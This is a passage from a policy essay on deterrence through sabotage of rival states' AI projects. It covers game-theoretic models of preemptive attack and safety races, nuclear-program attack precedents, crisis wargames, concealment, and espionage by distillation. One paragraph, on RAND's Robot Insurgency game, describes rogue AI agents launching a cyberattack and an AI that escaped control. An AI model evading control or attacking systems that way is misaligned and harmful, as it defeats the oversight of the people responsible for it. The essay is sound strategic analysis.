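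Some of this risk is a deliberate part of the MAIM proposal. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, the proposal calls for states to build datacenters in rural areas, where rivals could target them without killing civilians. Making a maiming attack less deadly should make the threat of one more believable, which helps deterrence, but it also removes one of the reasons not to attack.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either power could carry out such an attack on a large enough scale, arguing that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But a state that knew which sites mattered would not need to hit hundreds. Suppose a critical project could be at any one of 100 sites and an attacker can disable 10. The attack has a 10% chance of success. If the attacker learns that the project must be at one of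 12 sites, the chance rises to 83%, above the 62.5% that makes an attack worthwhile in the example.

Much of the harm from exposing large datacenters is already done, because commercial satellites show where they are. The sensitive information is which of them a project depends on, and inspectors could learn many details like this. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the military and civilian uses of AI are so closely integrated that monitoring them would expose both military and economic secrets.

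Some kinds of openness are less risky. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, favors moderate transparency, in which governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, but not a system's full design. A rival cannot work out where to attack from a benchmark score, so sharing one avoids the targeting problem. The rival can still learn from the score that a lead exists, however, so the commitment problem remains.

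### Fear of the other side's first move

In the argument so far, only the state that is falling behind has a reason to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling described how both sides might come to have one. In his illustration, an armed homeowner and an armed burglar meet at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to because he thinks the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

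Arnold applies the idea to MAIM as a "preemptive spiral". A state close to superintelligence expects its rival to attack, so it considers attacking first. The rival can foresee this, which gives it another reason to hurry.

Whether fear spirals depends on how much a state gains by moving first. Suppose each government has a 5% chance of attacking whatever the other does. Otherwise, it weighs the cost of attacking a rival that would have left it alone, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and which the rival cannot observe. Being attacked while waiting is worse by 40 than attacking at the same time as the rival. If x is the chance that the rival attacks, a government whose cost is A will attack when

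40x > (1 − x)A.

When governments fear a 5% chance of attack, a few that would lose little by attacking do so, which raises the chance to 7%. That frightens slightly more of them into attacking, and the chance settles at about 8.6%. If being caught waiting is worse by 80 instead of 40, each increase in fear causes a larger one until both governments are certain to attack.

The same thing happens, even at 40, if the initial chance of attack rises from 5% to 19%. A visible lead could cause this rise, because the leader knows its rival has seen the lead and can guess what the rival is considering.

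The spiral would probably be weaker under MAIM than in a nuclear crisis. A nuclear first strike is tempting because it might destroy the weapons the enemy would use to retaliate. Disabling a rival's datacenters leaves its missiles, its spies and most of its hackers in place, so the rival can still retaliate. A state therefore gains little protection by attacking first, unless it targets the rival's ability to attack. This could change as AI takes over more cyber operations, since the same datacenter might then hold both the project and the means of defending it.

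Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. They add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way one counts planes or missiles, and that a secret cyberattack might leave one side unaware that its forces were already compromised. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win. Better information would reduce this danger. Kreps goes further and argues that uncertainty about rivals, more than the power of AGI itself, would cause miscalculation. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers understood each other poorly. Her argument is strongest for wars that begin by mistake, and weaker for an attack by a state that correctly sees it is losing a decisive race.

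Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they say that any race for superintelligence would carry these dangers, even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that MAIM's measures should make states safer. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

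The commitment problem and the closing window for attack would exist without any doctrine. This is less clear for vulnerability, because "Superintelligence Strategy" advises states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, and a project that stays easy to disable also stays tempting to attack.

### Information and neglected safety

In another group of models, information about rivals is dangerous because it can worsen a race to the bottom on safety, not because it can provoke a war. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it with first formalizing this race to the bottom.

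In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The less safety the winner chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that ruins everyone. The model covers three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, know only their own, or know everyone's.

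The table shows the model's equilibria for two teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Safety ranges from 0 to 1, and capability ranges from 0 to either 1 or 2.

| What each team knows | Safety chosen by the winner | Average risk if capability runs to 1 | Average risk if capability runs to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | Half the maximum capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | Half its own capability | 67% | 33% |
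| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 67% | 42% |

A leader that can see its rival's progress needs only to stay ahead, so it takes only the safety precautions it can take without losing its lead. If the two are almost level, it takes almost none. Close competition therefore gives both sides more reason to cut corners on safety, even though it gives a lagging state less reason to attack.

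Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied a similar race, in which a better-performing competitor is more likely to win but not certain to. They also compared cases where capabilities are unknown, private or public. They found that when capabilities are revealed, competitors that learn they are far behind may become discouraged and stop taking risks, while those that learn they are close compete harder. Races also tend to be more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

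Roussel and colleagues study whether states would pause altogether. In their model, each of two states can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. States have most reason to race when they are nearly level, and certainty about the capability needed for superintelligence also encourages racing. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause more attractive because neither state is sure that racing would succeed. Watching a rival would only partly resolve this uncertainty, which is about the technology. But both states prefer to pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough.

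None of these models includes sabotage. Their results are indirectly relevant to MAIM, because a leader that neglects safety gives other states more reason to fear a loss of control.

### Why a greater disaster may not cause delay

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion than Roussel and colleagues about whether fear of disaster restrains a race. It models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, but a failure by either player ruins both.

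A simplified version illustrates the central result. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that deployment goes safely, D the loss from a disaster and I the cost of deploying. A player that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. If it waits, its rival deploys instead, and the player expects −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both cases, so the player should deploy whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

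With V = 100, π = 0.3, I = 10 and D = 1,000, deploying first has an expected value of −680 and waiting has one of −700. Both players would be far better off if neither deployed, but each prefers deploying first to waiting. The paper calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region". In this example, the region includes every prize worth between about 33 and 2,367. If D were 100, the upper limit would fall to about 267. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss.

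The result assumes that the rival will deploy if the player waits. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models an earlier stage, when states can still choose whether to race. According to the summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, mutual restraint can be stable at that stage if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Fear of disaster may therefore be more useful for preventing a race than for stopping one already under way.

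*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that verifying research slows the race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage. Sharing the benefits could reduce that instability, since a player that expects a good share has less reason to deploy first.

The model is about deployment, and its main result does not carry over directly to sabotage. Disabling a rival's project changes the chance of disaster, so the disaster term no longer cancels. In the example, waiting means a loss of 700, so an attack certain to prevent deployment would be worthwhile if it meant any smaller loss. A greater shared danger might therefore give the other state a stronger reason to attack the leader, even if it does not slow the leader down.

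### Making an attack less rewarding

Some of MAIM's critics would rather make attacks less tempting than rely on the threat of them. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant datacenters so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

Frelinger and Mueller build a broader strategy on this idea in their AGI Rideout proposal. They draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers stabilized their nuclear rivalry by building forces that could survive a first strike. The proposal combines a resilient AI ecosystem with the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Resilience discourages a rival from attacking when the United States is ahead, and the ability to counter those forces gives Washington less reason to attack when it is behind.

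Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- The United States and China formally commit themselves not to attack each other's AI progress, and show restraint in using new capabilities.
- American intelligence agencies learn as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere.
- The United States keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
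- Society as a whole becomes more resilient, with better protection for infrastructure and AI projects that can survive an attack.

Mazarr regards resilience as the most important element and admits that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries. He also wants to preserve many ways of retaliating, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

The earlier example shows how these measures could work together. If an attack succeeds with probability s, the lagging state attacks when s(a − b)F exceeds (1 − a) + C. The table starts with s at 90%.

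| Change | Expected gain from attacking | Cost of attacking | Does the state attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 2.50 | Yes |
| Resilience lowers the chance of success to 60% | 2.40 | 2.50 | No |
| Countermeasures or a believable promise raise its future share from 10% to 25% | 2.25 | 2.50 | No |
| The threat of retaliation raises the cost of an attack from 2 to 3.2 | 3.60 | 3.70 | No |
| Smaller changes in all three (75%, a 15% share and a cost of 2.3) | 2.63 | 2.80 | No |

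The last row is the most realistic, because no government can rely on any one of these measures. It also shows that good intelligence need not be dangerous, since a state that clearly sees its rival's lead has no reason to attack if an attack would probably fail and it expects to remain secure without one.

However, resilience can seriously weaken MAIM because it protects a state that is making a bid for dominance just as well as one that is not. In the earlier calculation of when a threat deters a secret race, even perfect detection could fail to deter if attacks worked only 60% of the time. Hardening that removes the temptation to attack would then also remove the deterrent against racing, so a government has to judge which danger is greater.

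Dispersing and hardening datacenters takes years, and much of the work is visible from above. A rival that already fears an American lead could see the time before the work is finished as its last chance to attack. The United States would therefore be safer starting the work while its lead still looked small.

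## Evidence from attacks on nuclear programs and from simulated AI crises

No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to stop it from building superintelligence, so the two hypotheses about visibility have not been tested directly. The closest evidence comes from nuclear programs. Governments have watched their rivals try to build nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and have sometimes bombed or sabotaged the facilities. Archives, memoirs and inspectors' reports show roughly how much these governments knew when they decided whether to attack.

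### China, 1963–64

The United States followed China's nuclear program closely but did not attack it. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to reconstruct the debate over whether to act against it. In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether Moscow would act against the program or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

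Satellite photographs showed American analysts China's nuclear facilities clearly but revealed little about the work inside them. In August 1964 an American intelligence estimate identified a test site at Lop Nur that could be ready in about two months, but the analysts thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year because they believed China was short of material for a bomb. They expected the first device to use plutonium and had misjudged China's progress in enriching uranium. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October. An agency that can count a rival's datacenters but cannot assess its algorithms could make a similar mistake.

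Better intelligence would probably not have changed the outcome. President Johnson's senior advisers had agreed in September that they would rather see a Chinese test than launch an unprovoked attack, though they were willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union. A State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly alter the balance of power and that bombing would set the program back only a few years. By the reasoning of the attack threshold, an attack was not worthwhile even if the threat was certain, because it would have prevented only a modest loss and was unlikely to have lasting success. China went on to deploy nuclear weapons, and an American president visited Beijing eight years after the test.

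### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. The reactor was unusually easy to observe. France had sold it to Iraq openly, French technicians worked at the site, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had reported no violation. But outsiders could not establish whether Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Israeli officials disagreed, and the heads of Mossad and military intelligence opposed the attack.

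Israel could see roughly when its opportunity to bomb the reactor would end, which helped it choose a date before then. Its government wanted to strike before the reactor started up, since bombing it afterward could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election at the end of the month and doubted that his opponent would act.

The Security Council condemned the attack, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to show that the bombing triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. The new program took a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later Iraq was close to a nuclear weapons capability. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s without discovering the program. The American target list included two nuclear sites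 at the start of the Gulf War in January 1991, and inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

After Israel destroyed a project it could watch, Iraq replaced it with one that nobody outside was watching. A state whose best-known datacenter has been hit would have the same reason to continue its work somewhere less conspicuous.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

Syria secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, and disguised the building. In the spring of 2007 Israel showed American officials photographs taken inside, which revealed a design like that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they could not find the other facilities it would need, such as a plant to separate plutonium.

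President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that this second judgment persuaded him not to bomb the site. He proposed exposing it and applying diplomatic pressure instead. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert thought this would be too slow for a danger so close to Israel, and Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

Israel and the United States shared the same evidence and agreed that the building at Al-Kibar was a nuclear reactor, but only Israel chose to bomb it. Israel expected to lose far more if Syria got a bomb, so it needed less proof that Syria intended to build one. Al-Kibar is the clearest support for the hypothesis that visibility invites attack, because Israel would have had no reason to bomb an anonymous building in the desert without the photographs.

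Syria did not retaliate. Israel said nothing officially for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to deny that it had lost anything important. Syria cleared the site and put up a new building before it let inspectors visit in June 2008. The inspectors found traces of uranium, but the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

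### Iraq, 2003

Iraq is the standard example of a false positive. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programs. Most agencies believed that it had restarted its nuclear program, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The inspectors who searched Iraq afterward concluded that it had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to revive it.

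Poor visibility explains part of the error. UN inspectors had left in December 1998, and for almost four years the agencies relied on defectors, intercepted purchases and inference. They had also learned in 1991 how much of Iraq's nuclear program they had missed after Osirak, so many analysts treated the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein, and it did not trust inspectors to find what a determined government wanted to hide. Accurate monitoring can prevent an attack over a false alarm only if the alarmed government believes the monitors and would not attack once reassured.

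Debs and Monteiro use this war to illustrate their model of preventive war. In it, the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming at all. MAIM's supporters want sabotage to be cheap and effective so that the threat is believable. If they succeed, a government would also need less evidence before sabotaging a rival.

### Iran

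Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert sabotage of AI projects to Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. The MIRI essay estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. IAEA inspectors were visiting Natanz at the time, and outside analysts used their published counts to work out that Iran had removed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and had about 19,000 installed by 2013.

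Stuxnet shows that sabotage and inspection can coexist for a time. It also shows that inspections can help attackers find out whether an attack worked, which they need to know. The theory tends to leave out this use of inspection. Saboteurs who degraded a rival's AI training run would have no inspectors' reports to consult.

The best evidence that inspection restrains attackers comes from the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers. Iran accepted much more intrusive inspection and limits on enrichment. The Obama administration calculated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. No government bombed Iran's nuclear sites while the agreement was in force, but this restraint may have come as much from the limits as from the inspections, because the limits left Iran with less material to worry about. The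 United States withdrew in 2018 although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. President Trump objected to the agreement's terms, so better monitoring could not have resolved his objection.

Iran then expanded its enrichment and began to restrict inspectors' access significantly in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post. In June of that year, saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran suggested that they might have exploited the IAEA's surveillance cameras, and it kept inspectors out of the workshop for months. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the accusation. Whether or not Iran believed it, sabotage had given the country a reason to treat monitoring equipment as a threat.

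By the summer of 2025, outsiders knew a great deal about Iran's uranium but much less about its intentions. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel maintained that Iranian scientists were secretly preparing to build one. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June.

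Inspections informed this decision more than they restrained it. Inspectors documented a growing uranium stockpile that had no convincing civilian use, and the board's finding gave the attackers a public justification. The finding probably did not cause the attack, since Israel had been preparing the operation for months and had its own sources inside Iran. Grossi said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, but his statement did not stop the war. Inspectors could not establish what Iran meant to do with its uranium by counting it accurately, and Israel was unwilling to wait for proof.

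### What the attackers could see afterward

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors have had no access to the bombed facilities since June 2025. The IAEA, which could once state the size of the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram, can no longer establish its size, composition or location.

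Several attempts to restore access failed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would work after the attacks (Ahmadova, 2025). By November inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attackers had not hit (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June the two sides signed a memorandum that set out principles for ending the war, and Reuters (2026) reported that the agency expected to resume inspections.

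In September 2026 Grossi said that inspectors had had virtually no access in Iran for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions. Murphy reports that the only inspections in the most recent quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station.

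In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued that the situation resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. In November 2026 Iran also cited its security and an American offer of a reward for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Although governments that refuse inspection have an interest in saying such things, Iran had been bombed in two successive years, and a list of surviving equipment and its locations would help anyone planning a third campaign.

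An attack on an AI project could reduce visibility even more than an attack on a nuclear program. Enriched uranium is heavy and hard to produce without large plants, and inspectors had measured it. The weights of a trained model fit on a few storage devices, and a state can copy them before or during an attack. After bombing a datacenter, the attacker might not know whether the model still existed, and the target would have good reason not to reveal this.

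The table compares the five decisions to attack or refrain. Stuxnet is not included, because little is publicly known about what its creators believed.

| Case | Evidence of the facilities | Evidence of a plan to build weapons | Attack | Visibility afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Strong | Strong | None | China announced its test |
| Osirak, 1981 | Conclusive | Disputed | Israel | Much lower, as Iraq's work became secret |
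| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Strong | Disputed | Israel, after the US declined | Low, as Syria cleared the site |
| Iraq, 2003 | Weak and misleading | Weak and misleading | US-led invasion | Complete, under occupation |
| Iran, 2025 | Conclusive for declared sites | Disputed | Israel, then the US | Much lower, as inspectors lost access |

The evidence of a weapons program was strongest for China, which nobody attacked, and weakest for Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Five cases cannot establish a general rule, but they count against any simple claim that certainty about a program either causes or prevents attacks. The danger to the attacker seems to have mattered more. China was enormous, had fought American troops in Korea and was formally allied with the Soviet Union. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and no great power was willing to fight for them.

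### The statistical evidence

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined the question with a larger sample in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They compiled a data set of the occasions from 1941 to 2000 when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in states without nuclear weapons. They then used statistical models of pairs of states in each year to find what made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely.

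"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" mainly finds that states use or consider force when a particular country's acquisition of nuclear weapons would greatly threaten them. Three conditions increased the likelihood: the two states had fought each other before, the state with the nuclear program was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests diverged. The study also counts attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. This is a strength, because a list of bombings alone would leave out cases like China in 1964, when the United States considered attacking its nuclear program.

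These three conditions describe how threatening the program would look to the other state, not how much that state knew about it. The omission is hard to fix because visibility affects which events enter the data. A government cannot consider attacking a program it has not discovered, so Iraq's secret work in the 1980s would appear as years in which nobody thought of attacking. Historians may also miss deliberations that remain classified. Even if good visibility did make attacks more likely, it would be difficult to show this from such records.

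The data also end before al-Kibar, the Iraq war and the attacks on Iran, and they cover only targets without nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM concerns two nuclear powers. Still, the results suggest that Washington would find a Chinese lead more alarming than a similar French lead, regardless of what satellites showed, because China is autocratic and its interests diverge from those of the United States.

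North Korea is a better guide to what happens when a target can hit back. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of how much plutonium it had made. The Clinton administration considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor in 1994 but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would devastate Seoul. Because of that danger, the administration responded to good information first with a threat and then with a deal that froze the reactor and put inspectors at the site. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

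Successful deterrence is even harder to find in the record. If a government never starts a weapons program because it expects to be caught and bombed, there is no facility to photograph and no case for Fuhrmann and Kreps to count. South Africa is one of a few partial successes. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite found that it was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, which confirmed the finding, and South Africa abandoned the test under pressure from several governments. But it continued the rest of the program indoors, where satellites could not see it, enriching uranium and secretly building six weapons that it later dismantled.

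Libya gave up its nuclear program in December 2003, two months after the United States and its partners intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for the country. Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq. Others pointed out that Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years and had opened talks before the invasion. The interception probably helped by making denial pointless, but nobody can say how much the fear of attack contributed.

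### Simulated crises

RAND uses a series of simulations called Day After AGI to study crises that have not happened. Players act as senior American officials advising the president. Rich Girven of RAND describes a year in which the team ran 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours (about 13 players per session). RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

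*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to MAIM. The players first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American company wanted government support because it had crossed a threshold it claimed represented AGI.

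The reports left players debating whether China's timetable was technically plausible and whether the American company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. Their advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who believed the first state to reach it would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, some of which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

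Like the Americans and Israelis who disagreed over al-Kibar, the players had the same information but chose differently because they disagreed about the stakes. This fits the earlier attack-threshold calculation but is weaker evidence about visibility. All six groups heard about the Chinese program from the start, so the runs cannot show how players would have behaved with better or worse intelligence. The players also advised only one government, and no opposing team could react to their decisions.

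RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on another scenario, Robot Insurgency, describes a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Players found that they needed to know who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. MAIM would make the cause harder to identify, because if a laboratory's systems failed during a crisis, its government might have to decide quickly whether the cause was a rival's sabotage, an ordinary fault or an AI that had escaped control.

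A different exercise, Intelligence Rising, puts players on competing teams. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

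The game's facilitators have identified recurring patterns from 43 sessions over four years. Players try to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it and make the situation less stable. Teams often reach international agreements but have trouble making them last. These are the impressions of people who designed and refereed the game, and they may have built some of the patterns into it. In Paris, for example, the moderator decided how a chip blockade would affect the risk of war, which in a real crisis would depend on the Chinese government's response.

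The most relevant account of sabotage is Abecassis's in the MIRI essay, which draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both kept making progress, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is limited. The essay does not give the number of runs.

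Abecassis calls the result stable, and it is less frightening than a war. But the threat of sabotage deterred neither side from continuing, so this isn't the outcome MAIM is meant to produce. It looks more like the mutual sabotage in Root's model. Stuxnet had a similar effect on Iran, which lost some centrifuges and time but kept enriching.

Mutual sabotage might also be less stable in reality than in a game. If it slows both sides equally, the leader stays ahead. But if the leader starts six months ahead and sabotage cuts its pace to 70% of normal and the follower's to 90%, the follower gains a fifth of a month's progress every month and catches up after two and a half years. Saboteurs can do the most damage to the projects they can observe best, which would probably be the American ones. An American government that noticed its lead shrinking would have to choose between tighter secrecy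 and heavier attacks of its own.

Players in all these exercises know that nobody will die and that the session will end in a few hours, so they may attack more readily than real officials would. They may also give up too easily on a program that a real government had spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars building. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the level of aggression in any one group, because the unrealistic incentives affect every group. Organizers could therefore test the two hypotheses directly by running the same crisis many times, giving some teams accurate intelligence about their rival and others only rumors.

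## Concealment, espionage and agreed inspection

A government that knows a rival is watching its AI project can hide the project, make it look weaker than it is, or protect it so well that an attack would fail. It can also let inspectors in, which would answer many of the rival's questions but might help the rival plan an attack.

### Hiding and understating

A state that fears sabotage wants its AI project to look weak, at least until an attack could no longer stop it. In the AI Frontiers commentary, Arnold expects states to combine secrecy with disinformation that understates their progress, perhaps with help from AI. Arnold considers this rational for China, which would want both to avoid sabotage and to win, but thinks it would destabilize MAIM, especially if Washington discovered the deception.

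A company can easily understate its progress by keeping its best model secret. The rival knows this, so it learns little from a claim of modest progress, which the company would make whether its project was harmless or dangerous.

Concealment can also backfire. In the earlier attack-threshold example, one project in ten was a decisive threat, and the less accurate monitor detected 80% of threats while raising false alarms over 20% of harmless projects. Suppose dangerous projects start hiding, which halves the detection rate to 40%, and the watching government knows this. The probability that a project is a threat when there is no alarm becomes

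(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.78, or about 7.7%.

Before projects hid their work, a project that raised no alarm had a 2.7% probability of being dangerous. A government that stood to lose 1,000 attacked whenever the probability exceeded 5%, so it attacked only after an alarm. With hiding, the probability exceeds 5% even without an alarm, so this government attacks every project, including the harmless ones. A government that stood to lose 300 had a threshold of 16.7%. It still attacks only after an alarm, and more of the dangerous projects escape. Hiding therefore protects a project from a rival that fears a moderate loss but can provoke an attack from one that fears a much larger loss.

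### Dispersing and burying

Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building a datacenter underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The largest sites now take a little under two years to build, so a buried one might take five to ten. Satellites could watch much of the excavation, and the chips would give off as much heat as they do above ground. The co-authors' proposal depends on datacenters staying vulnerable, which is a reason to treat their estimate with caution. But even if the true delay were half as long, a state that began digging when a rival threatened it would probably finish too late.

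Spreading a project over many smaller sites is a more practical defense. Delaney thinks the United States might keep racing despite maiming attacks if it could use hardened sites or distributed training, in which separate datacenters work on one model. These preparations would take time and money, and China might catch up in the meantime.

Dispersal should get easier. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms, chips and distributed training will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without big datacenters. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the illustrative rate used earlier, work that needs 1,000 megawatts today would need about 37 megawatts after three years. A site of that size would be hard to pick out among ordinary datacenters. The leading companies would benefit from the same algorithms and still have far more chips, so a hidden project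 could match today's models more easily than it could take the lead.

### When only missiles are left

Better defenses would also limit the threats a rival could make. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect well-funded projects to tighten their physical security and use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their software. If missile strikes were the only threat left, they think deterrence would be dangerously unstable. They imagine a state that has begun to hide its most advanced work, and a rival that considers firing on a datacenter because it wrongly believes the work is there.

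This could happen well before every project is secure. A state with weak cyber forces would run out of milder options sooner than a stronger one, and might see missiles as its only protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. The middle steps of MAIM's escalation ladder may therefore be weaker than the proposal assumes.

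Hardening makes a government need more evidence before it attacks. In the attack-threshold example, covert sabotage carried a loss of 30 and worked 60% of the time, so a government that stood to lose 1,000 attacked at a probability of 5%. If hardening forced it to use missiles, which worked as often but carried a loss of 300 because of likely retaliation, the threshold would rise to 50%. An alarm from the better monitor, which was right 84% of the time, would still justify an attack, but one from the less accurate monitor, which was right 31% of the time, no longer would. Hardening would therefore make attacks rarer but far more dangerous.

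Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not conclude that states should abandon deterrence, because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater.

### Spying that also steals

Espionage can reveal what happens inside a laboratory without the owner's permission. But a spy who learns about a rival's progress often learns the methods behind it too, and Arnold sees only a fine line between monitoring a project and stealing from it. During the Cold War, the superpowers tolerated some of each other's spying because it reassured them both. Spying on AI projects carries a risk that satellite photographs of missile silos did not, because a spy can copy an AI model and the copy works as well as the original.

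*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) collects the American complaints. It is an advocacy brief from the America First Policy Institute and treats separate incidents as one coordinated campaign, but some of its evidence is specific. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI trade secrets. Ding had reportedly boasted that his side needed only to copy Google's computing platform and improve it, which is a competitor's goal rather than an attempt to check whether Google was close to superintelligence.

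The larger dispute is about distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Mahmood cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese developers generated over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also reported distillation that broke their terms of service. In 2025, a US House committee judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its R1 model.

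Developers also commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The American companies object to competitors distilling their models without permission. Mahmood argues that repeated copying best explains why Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones, but learning from published research could produce the same pattern.

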